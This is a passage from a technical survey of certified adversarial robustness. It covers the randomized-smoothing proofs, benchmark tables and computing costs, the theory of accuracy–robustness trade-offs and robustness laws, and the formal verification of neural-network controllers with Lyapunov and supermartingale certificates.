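Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies fall in class A, then p is 0.9 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. With only 1,000 copies and the same share in class A, p would be about 0.87 and the radius about 0.56.

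This guarantee applies only to the smoothed model g. The base classifier may still change its answer well inside the radius, so anyone who wants the protection has to deploy g and run the base classifier many times for every answer.

When there are many classes, A can win with less than half the votes. The full theorem covers this case with the radius (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper limit on the runner-up's probability. With σ = 1, p = 0.45 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.58, while the simpler formula gives no guarantee. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the difference between the formulas matters most at large σ, where the votes spread over more classes.

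### Why the vote share is enough

Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves by r too, and it still overlaps the old cloud. We know only that f returns A on a share p of the old cloud, so we have to assume the f for which the move does the most damage. Cohen and colleagues showed that this worst f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move. For that f, the share of A falls from p to

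Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half exactly when r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the votes, and a move of 0.64 may leave it with only 50%. Because the worst f is a possible classifier, no larger radius can follow from p alone.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a second proof that connects smoothing to Lipschitz constants. If P(x) is the probability that f returns class A when noise is added to x, then Φ⁻¹(P(x)) has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever f is. The radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, as before. Because the noise level sets the bound on that constant, training only has to raise the vote share.

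The proof also makes random testing much more informative than it is for an ordinary model, where random tests can miss rare failures. A smoothed model's answer depends on how often each class comes up under noise, and these frequencies can change only slowly as the input changes. A test at x therefore covers every nearby input. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of inputs, unlike the size of a test grid.

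### Training a network to work under noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier is usually right on noisy inputs. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius that can be certified at that σ with 100,000 copies. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy copies of the training images, a method known as noise augmentation.

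Salman and colleagues added adversarial training. Their attack searches for the nearby input whose noisy copies have the lowest average probability for the correct class. They then train the model on noisy copies of that input.

The attack has to average the probabilities before computing the loss. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.01 on another. Lowering the second probability to 0.001 adds 2.3 to that copy's loss, but it lowers the average probability by less than half a percentage point and hardly affects the vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried an attack on the average loss and found it ineffective. Training with the new attack raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 from 43% to 58%. Adversarial training of the base classifier alone gave noticeably worse certificates.

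In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) needed no robustness training. They passed each noisy image through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise, and gave the result to an ordinary classifier. The two networks together count as the base classifier, so the theorem still applies.

They ran the denoiser only once per copy. The usual procedure of many small steps, which adds fresh noise at each step, produced sharper pictures with invented details that misled the classifier. Training the denoiser on a wide range of noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the classifier was 72.3% accurate with that denoiser, but only 60.1% accurate with one trained only at σ = 0.5.

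Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) showed how the denoiser's remaining errors reach the classifier in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the estimated noise, so the same error distorts the image more at high σ. The team searched for the noise that misled the classifier most, trained the classifier on it, and reported the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

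### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing was the first method to certify full-size ImageNet pictures. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent at four ℓ2 radii and includes two methods from 2025. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) trains a single network to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each image.

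| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Adversarial training (Salman and colleagues) | 56 | 43 | 37 | 28 |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Single network (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
| σ chosen per image (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

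In every row except the last, each figure comes from the σ that worked best at that radius, so no single model achieves all the figures in a row. Most of these tests used only 500 or 1,000 images, which makes differences of two or three points unreliable.

Carlini and colleagues lead at small radii partly because their classifier is stronger, with 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. When Lei and colleagues repeated the method with a classifier of 81.35% accuracy, it certified 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1. All the methods in the table certify far more at radius 1 than LipNeXt's 22.4%, although LipNeXt's guarantee is certain and takes one run.

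### Choosing the noise level

A small σ keeps the image legible but limits the radius. Even if the model gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label, the radius is only 3.2σ, or 0.8 for σ = 0.25. Sun and colleagues tested a denoising model on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, it certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 but, because of this limit, none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3% at radius 1, but its accuracy at radius 0 fell from 86.6% to 48.0%.

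The obvious remedy of picking the best σ for each image can invalidate the proof. The theorem assumes that the original image and the attacker's changed version get the same σ, but with this method they may get different ones. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructed a case in which such a method returns a false radius.

Sun and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified region. They use a second smoothed model to choose σ, and they certify its choice in the same way that they certify a predicted class. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii, and the two chances of error are added together. On ImageNet, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, about four points more than their method. At radius 2, the fixed σ certified none, while their method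 certified 17.0%.

Too much noise can also erase a class. In the earlier example with class A between −1 and 1 and class B on either side, the point at 0 is 1 away from the nearest boundary. If we could measure the vote exactly, smoothing would give these radii:

| σ | Share of votes for A at 0 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
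| 1.5 | 49.5% | None, since the answer is now B |

At σ = 1.5 the smoothed model never predicts A, even though the base classifier is perfect. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the same effect with more inputs: bounded regions shrink and eventually vanish as σ grows, and the largest radius that any σ can certify falls as the number of inputs rises. In practice, classes that differ only in fine detail would probably be affected first.

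### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ2 radius r, which guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d for an input with d values. This can be enough at small radii. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of images at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with 86.2% clean accuracy. This exceeds the roughly 65% that later methods reached by training on bounds, though Salman's network probably had extra training data and its guarantee is statistical.

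At 8/255 the comparison reverses, and smoothing does worse. The required ℓ2 radius is 1.74, and Salman and colleagues certified at most 25% of images at 1.75, compared with about 36% for interval-based training and 40% for SortNet. On a full-size ImageNet picture, 8/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of about 12, six times the largest in the table above.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures also tolerate more noise. Averaging each four-by-four block of a 224-by-224 picture divides the noise by four, so the picture can take four times as much noise as its 56-by-56 version. √d is also four times larger, so if r grows by the same factor, the ℓ∞ radius r/√d stays the same at the higher resolution.

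### What each certificate costs

As a form of testing, smoothing treats the network as a black box. It needs no access to the weights and works for any architecture and size, but each certificate takes thousands of runs. The best possible case is a model that gives the same answer on every noisy copy. Even then, the radius grows slowly with the number of copies. These figures are for σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of error:

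| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture on one graphics card. On a newer card, Lei and colleagues measured almost four minutes per picture for the diffusion method and 52 minutes for a variant that repeats the denoising and takes a vote. A smaller version of their own network took 53 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. Using 10,000 copies cut the time to 6 seconds and lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by only 0.4 percentage points.

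Answering without a certificate takes fewer runs of the model. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues' model answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of ImageNet pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a change just inside the certified radius may make the vote too close for the model to answer.

Hu and colleagues object that a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it takes many more runs. Whether 0.1% is too high depends on the use. The objection about runs seems overstated, because in the best case, cutting the chance of error to one in a million only doubles the number of runs needed for the same radius.

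*RRISE* (2026) describes methods that reduce the number of model runs by stopping once the estimate is stable or using fewer noisy copies for easy inputs. These methods keep the guarantee, but according to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), a certificate can still take hundreds or thousands of runs.

Predicting the radius with another network is faster, but an overestimated radius is not a valid certificate. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the network overestimated the radius for about a fifth of test inputs, by roughly 30% on average.

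*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network. It reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% on CIFAR-10 for input changes whose absolute values sum to at most 3, compared with 29.2% for the best sampled result in its comparison. The 76.1% is certified only if the approximation's error has a proven limit.

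### A misleading average

Many papers on randomized smoothing rank methods by average certified radius, which is the mean radius over the test set, counting wrong answers as zero. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao et al., 2024) proves that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a model that always answers "cat" is right on 10% of CIFAR-10, and noise never changes its answer. With σ = 10 and 100,000 noisy copies of each image, every cat image has a certified radius of 38, so the average is 3.8.

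The average also favours easy images, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to its radius, while going from 60% to 70% adds only 0.27σ. The 2024 paper found that existing training methods had improved the average while making models less robust on hard images. It achieved the best average so far on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. It recommends reporting how the base classifier's accuracy under noise is distributed over the test images, which shows whether a method has helped the hard ones.

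## How much accuracy do these properties cost, and is the cost unavoidable?

Almost every method so far has lowered clean accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) points out that a self-driving car's designer who has to choose may well give up robustness, because the car sees ordinary street signs all the time and adversarial ones rarely.

The loss of accuracy could have three kinds of cause. The task itself may not allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust. There may be too little training data, or the network may be too small. The loss could also come from the demand for a proof, if robust networks can be trained but a given method cannot prove them robust. Better training can help only with the second and third kinds.

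### A task that forces the choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak features. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is η·y plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

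With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03·y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03·y, which makes the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so that sign is still right 95% of the time.

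No classifier can avoid this. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and a classifier with 99% clean accuracy must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of those. The attack makes each example with a correct strong feature look like an example with the opposite label and a wrong strong feature, so the classifier gets at least four fifths of the attacked examples wrong too. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the strong feature is correct. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, whereas a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

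More data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution. Tsipras and colleagues saw hints of the same thing in real images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when they trained on only a few images, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when they used the full datasets. They suggest that ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from weak, brittle features that robustly trained networks can't rely on.

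### How far apart are real classes?

If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their perturbation sets overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both. Yang and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets.

| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
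| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The measurements exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images, such as a house-number image that appears twice with different labels. Every distance in the table is more than 2ε.

They also proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a smooth function exists that classifies every input correctly and robustly up to radius r. The function scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and chooses the class with the lowest score. At any real example, the true class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the true class still has the lowest score. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times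 the usual perturbation limit ε.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. This answers Tsipras and colleagues' example fairly directly. The classes in that example overlap because normally distributed noise is unbounded, and the theorem applies only when the perturbation size ε is at least the gap between the class means of a weak feature.

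That conclusion seems a bit too strong. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 only means that at least one of an image's 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness steps. Random noise images with random labels would easily pass the same test, but nobody could learn to predict their labels. The function in the proof also needs the distance to every possible cat picture, not just those in the training set. So the measurements remove one argument for an unavoidable conflict, but they don't show that a robust classifier can be learned from the available data. Yang and colleagues accept that training is the open problem, and that curated benchmarks may be cleaner than real tasks.

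### What a Lipschitz limit allows

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that smooth functions can classify well, because a limit on the Lipschitz constant restricts how steep the scores are but not the shape of the decision boundary. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a function with a constant of 1, the same decision boundary and the same accuracy. They trained a network with a constant of at most 1 to trace the outline of a Koch snowflake, which is almost a fractal, and another to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy.

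Lipschitz-constrained networks often have lower accuracy in practice, and Béthune and colleagues attribute much of this to the loss function. The logistic loss with temperature, log(1 + e^(−τ·m)), multiplies the margin m by a number τ, which most software sets to 1. Raising τ has the same effect as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant.

For example, suppose 20 training examples lie on a line, with nine of class A at 0, one of class B at 2, one of class A at 3 and nine of class B at 5. The table compares two functions with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

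| | Three boundaries (1.5, 2.5, 3.5) | One boundary (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 18 |
| Margin of the 18 outer examples | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Margin of the 2 inner examples | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average loss, τ = 1 | 0.229 | 0.168 |
| Average loss, τ = 10 | 0.001 | 0.501 |

With τ = 1, training selects a function that gets two examples wrong, while with τ = 10 it selects one with three boundaries that gets them all right. Which function is better depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.4, the function with three boundaries is provably robust at all 20 examples and the other at 18. At a radius of 2, the function with three boundaries is provably robust at none, and the other is still provably robust at 18. No classifier can be right and robust at all 20 examples for a radius of 2, because two examples of different classes are only 1 apart. A trade-off becomes unavoidable when the radius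 exceeds half the distance between the classes. In Yang and colleagues' measurements, the usual ε is below that point.

As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average margin, with wrong answers counted as negative. Béthune and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier can be wrong almost half the time, even when the classes do not overlap. They also tuned the loss towards accuracy, and a small network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10. The guaranteed radii shrink as the loss is tuned this way, as they did when Chiron and colleagues raised L.

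Ordinary training does not limit the Lipschitz constant, and its loss can approach zero only if that constant grows without bound. Béthune and colleagues observed this growth on MNIST, where the spectral norm of the weights increased fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. Some of the steepness of ordinary networks therefore does not improve accuracy.

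### Why robust learning needs more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task that a learner with enough examples can solve both accurately and robustly. Each of d features is normally distributed, with a mean of +1 or −1 for one class and the opposite mean for the other. A natural way to learn is to multiply each training example by its label, average the results and use the averages as weights.

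Suppose d = 10,000 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. With a single training example, these weights classify about 99.99% of new inputs correctly. But if an attacker can change every feature by 0.25, accuracy drops to about 50%, no better than guessing. With ten training examples, accuracy is above 99.9% with or without the attack.

Weights learned from one example are mostly noise. On an ordinary input, the errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel. An attacker who can change each feature by up to ε pushes it against the sign of its weight, so the effects all add up and the total damage is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

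Schmidt and colleagues proved that when the noise is as large as it can be with one example still enough for clean accuracy, robust learning needs at most about ε²·√d examples, where ε is the size of the perturbation and d is the number of inputs. They also proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with fewer than about ε²·√d/log d. The extra data needed for robustness therefore grows with the number of inputs.

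In a second version of the task, every feature is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values removes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that adding a rounding step to a network gave it almost the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. This probably explains part of the large difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10 results in this field.

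On CIFAR-10, the evidence for a shortage of data is strong. Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the training images almost perfectly under attack, but its accuracy under attack on test images was only 47%, about 50 points lower. Yang and colleagues measured a gap of the same size. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of individual images. In a network trained with TRADES, dropout narrowed the gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points. Accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.5% to 84.7%. Since both improved, the network without dropout had not yet reached any unavoidable trade-off between them.

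The same holds for certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, argue that robust classifiers that generalise well exist but are hard to learn. As Brau and colleagues report, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, 20 more points would take 16 times as many images.

### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

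Robustness may also need larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered functions with p adjustable parameters that fit n training examples with d inputs each. They proved that, apart from constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(n·d/p).

About n parameters are generally enough to fit n training examples with d input values each, but the model's Lipschitz constant L is then around √d. Keeping L from growing with d takes about n·d parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit would need about 154 million parameters. With 1.5 million parameters, L would have to be about ten times larger.

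The theorem has three assumptions.

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and small changes in them change the function only a little.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Normal distributions in many dimensions have this property, and so do points spread evenly over a sphere. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
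- The labels contain some randomness, and the function fits them more closely than that randomness would allow anyone to predict.

By isoperimetry, any single function with a small L cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1, and at least one of these has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). If the labels are random, the chance that this function fits all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−n·d/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least n·d/L².

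About n·d parameters are also enough to fit the training set smoothly, but the function that shows this would not be useful in practice. It stores every training image with its label and puts a small smooth bump around each, so it returns zero for any image that is not close to a stored one. The law concerns only smooth fitting of the training set and does not guarantee accuracy on new images.

Later work shows that the figure of 154 million depends heavily on the assumption about the inputs. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaced isoperimetry with exponential concentration, which allows smooth functions to take unusual values more often. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) assumed only that the inputs are bounded. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

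| Assumption about the inputs | Lower limit on L | Parameters needed for constant L on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(n·d/p) | 154 million |
| Exponential concentration, large p | n·√d/p | 2.8 million |
| Bounded | √(n/p) | 50,000 |

Peter proved that the full law holds under exponential concentration when p times a logarithmic factor is below about 61 per training example. A smooth fit can require far more than that, and above this threshold the limit is actually weaker for some distributions. Nobody knows which row describes photographs.

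Bubeck and Sellke compared their theory with real networks, though they called the comparison highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so for MNIST they replaced the input dimension d with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This predicts that a robust network needs one to ten million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the largest LipNeXt model has.

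However, size alone does not make a model robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues showing that random-feature models, in which the first layer stays random and only the last is trained, are fragile at any size. A large model is also not always necessary, because the law does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke mention experiments in which stopping early helped.

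### More images and more computing

Adversarial training is the best test of how far data and scale can reduce the loss of accuracy, because people have invested the most in it. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the number and quality of training images. Their network, trained on generated images, kept about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 47% under a weaker attack for Schmidt and colleagues' network in 2018.

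Accuracy on unchanged test images rose too, from about 87% for Schmidt and colleagues' network to 93.6% for the MeanSparse network, which builds on this newer kind of training. That is almost the same as the 93.8% that Yang and colleagues got from ordinary training on the original 50,000 images. Ordinary networks also improve with more data, so a gap in accuracy remains, but data and scale have closed much of it.

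Further gains in robust accuracy seem to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues estimate that training the 74% network took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues use their formulas to predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take around 10^30 operations, a billion times as many.

The predicted ceiling may be partly due to the images themselves. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the changed images no longer fit their labels. If this small study is right, the task does limit accuracy at 8/255 after all, but only mildly. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' measurements, because a blurred image of 32 by 32 pixels can be far from every image of another class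 and still be so ambiguous that a small change makes it unrecognisable.

Generated images also help when the robustness has to be proved, as the results for LipNeXt and BRONet showed.

### What the proof itself costs

Isolating the accuracy lost to provability requires clean, attacked and certified accuracy at the same ε, preferably for the same architecture. Melis and colleagues provide these figures for AD-CERT, in which an adversarially trained teacher guides a student that also trains on interval bounds. The difference between the teacher's clean accuracy and the student's certified accuracy splits into three parts, shown here in percentage points.

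| | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's clean accuracy | 99.4 | 88.7 | 73.6 | 46.8 |
| Attacks break the teacher | −5.6 | −16.3 | −31.6 | −13.6 |
| Student is weaker under attack | +0.8 | −4.0 | −5.3 | −2.0 |
| No attack succeeds, but no proof either | −0.7 | −3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Student's certified accuracy | 94.0 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 28.2 |

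Most of the difference in accuracy does not come from requiring a proof. The last two losses, which do, total about 7 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 6 at 8/255 and 5 on TinyImageNet. On MNIST they are almost zero because the student resists attacks better than its teacher.

Requiring a proof reduces clean accuracy much more. Melis and colleagues also trained students without the interval term. At 2/255, such a student had 88.6% clean accuracy and 73.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 79.2% and 68.4% with the term. At 8/255, clean accuracy was 77.1% without the term and 53.7% with it, although the teacher was also about five points better in the run without it. Training on intervals seems to discard many features that help on unchanged images but that an attacker could have exploited.

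For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one can now attempt a rough account of the whole distance from perfect robust accuracy to the student's certified 35.8%.

| Range of robust accuracy | Points | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 100% to 90% | 10 | Images that become ambiguous when changed |
| 90% to 74% | 16 | Data and computing beyond present means |
| 74% to 42% | 32 | Data, network size and computing that Bartoldson and colleagues used and Melis and colleagues did not |
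| 42% to 36% | 6 | The demand for a proof |

On these figures, data and scale explain about three quarters of the lost accuracy. The estimate combines results from very different networks and relies on a fitted formula and a small human study, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful.

The result in the last row also depends on the starting point, a seven-layer network that is not very robust to begin with. Among the best networks of any kind, requiring a proof appears to lower accuracy far more. The highest empirical robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 75%, while the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is SortNet's 40.4%. The data and computing that took adversarial training from 42% to 74% have produced no comparable rise in certified accuracy at this ε, where Kaulen and colleagues found that interval-based methods have stalled.

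No known theorem shows that this 35-point gap is unavoidable. Baader and colleagues proved that, for any robust classifier with a clear margin, there is a corresponding network that interval arithmetic can in principle certify. For Lipschitz certificates, Béthune and colleagues showed that even the most accurate possible classifier has a version whose score is ideal because it equals the distance to the decision boundary, so certification need not reduce accuracy or robustness. Researchers have not yet managed to train such networks for photographs.

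## Does the approach work for controllers?

A controller is a function that reads measurements, such as an angle and a speed, and returns an action, such as a motor torque. Many controllers have fewer than ten inputs and a few dozen neurons, and engineers can state in physical terms what the controller must do. A verifier can therefore sometimes cover every situation the controller should handle, whereas certificates for image classifiers usually cover only small changes to particular photographs. Verifying a controller is still difficult because each action changes the next input, so a small error now can cause a larger one later.

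### One property over a whole region

The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, have five inputs: the distance to an intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side), and the system gives the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced an exact verifier and tested it on these networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could analyse. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that the verifier solves the linear equations first and deals with ReLUs only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of them.

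One standard property concerns encounters in which both aircraft are fast and the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the other aircraft. For every combination of values in these ranges, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. These encounters form a five-dimensional box, and nobody has ever recorded most of them. Local robustness would cover only small sets around encounters for which somebody already knew the right answer.

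Even so, the property covers only one piece of advice. It doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart, which also depends on how they move afterwards and what the network advises next.

### What feedback changes

Take a system with one state x, its distance from a target, and an action u. Without control, it drifts 20% further away at each step:

next x = 1.2·x + u.

The controller measures x and applies u = −k·(measured x), so its Lipschitz constant is k. Suppose each measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1.

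| k | Next x without errors | How far repeated errors can push x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1·x | No limit |
| 0.3 | 0.9·x | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.5·x | 0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | −0.8·x | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | −1.1·x | No limit |

With k = 0.3, one error moves x by at most 0.03, but nine tenths of that deviation remains at the next step, so repeated errors can add up to 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.30. If k is below 0.2, the controller is too weak to stabilise the system, and if k is above 2.2, it overshoots further at each step. The smoothest controller is therefore not the best one here, and a smoothness penalty has to leave the controller steep enough to control the system.

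Bounds also get looser over time. With k = 0.7 and exact measurements, x halves at every step. But plain interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, so if x lies between −1 and 1, it puts the next x between −1.9 and 1.9. After ten steps the interval reaches ±613, while the true state is within 0.001 of the target.

### A certificate that needs only one step

A Lyapunov function makes it unnecessary to follow the system through time. It gives each state x a number V(x), like an energy, that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed percentage at every step, the system must approach the target, so a verifier only has to check one step from every state in the region. In the example with k = 0.7, V(x) = |x| is a Lyapunov function because it halves at each step.

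A system's region of attraction is the set of states from which it is certain to reach the target. Engineers usually verify part of this region by choosing a limit ρ and showing that V falls at each step wherever V(x) is below ρ. They also have to show that the next state stays inside the region they have checked.

For complicated systems nobody knows a suitable V in advance, so researchers train a network to represent it, often together with the controller. A learner and a verifier take turns:

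1. The learner adjusts V until it falls at a set of sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state where V does not fall.
3. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, the learner adds it to the samples and trains again. If the verifier proves that none exists, V is a certificate.

### Proving stability in a random system with a finite grid

Random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, can make V rise at some steps even if the controller is good. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, therefore required only that V fall on average. Their certificate, a ranking supermartingale, is never negative, and at every state outside a target region it satisfies

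average of V at the next state ≤ V(x) − ε

for some fixed ε above zero. The system must also be unable to leave the target region once it is inside. Lechner and colleagues proved that the system then reaches the region with probability 1, in at most V(x)/ε steps on average from a starting state x.

To check this condition on a continuous region, they used the grid argument from earlier. Suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes. The verifier checks a slightly stricter condition at the grid points:

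average of V at the next state < V(x) − τ·K, with K = L_V·(L_f·(L_π + 1) + 1).

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the system and the controller. Moving the state by τ changes the action by at most L_π·τ, so the next state changes by at most L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ. V changes by at most L_V·L_f·(L_π + 1)·τ at the next state and by at most L_V·τ at the current state. The formula for K comes from adding these two bounds, which gives τ·K.

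In the example with k = 0.7, suppose measurements are exact but random gusts push x by up to 0.1 in either direction. States run from −0.5 to 0.5, and the target region runs from −0.2 to 0.2. With V(x) = |x|, K is 1.2 × 1.7 + 1 = 3.04. Every state outside the target region is within 0.0375 of one of eight grid points, four on each side. The proof therefore requires V, averaged over the gusts, to fall by more than about 0.114 at each point. It falls by at least 0.119, so eight checks prove that the system is stable. If K were twice as large, the proof would need 18 points.

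Lechner and colleagues kept K small by penalising the Lipschitz constant L_V during training when it rose above a threshold, and by limiting the controller's constant. The printed formula for the penalty on L_V has its two terms the wrong way round, probably by mistake. The verifier splits the range of disturbances into cells and uses interval arithmetic to find an upper limit in each, because sampling the disturbances would give only a statistical estimate of the average.

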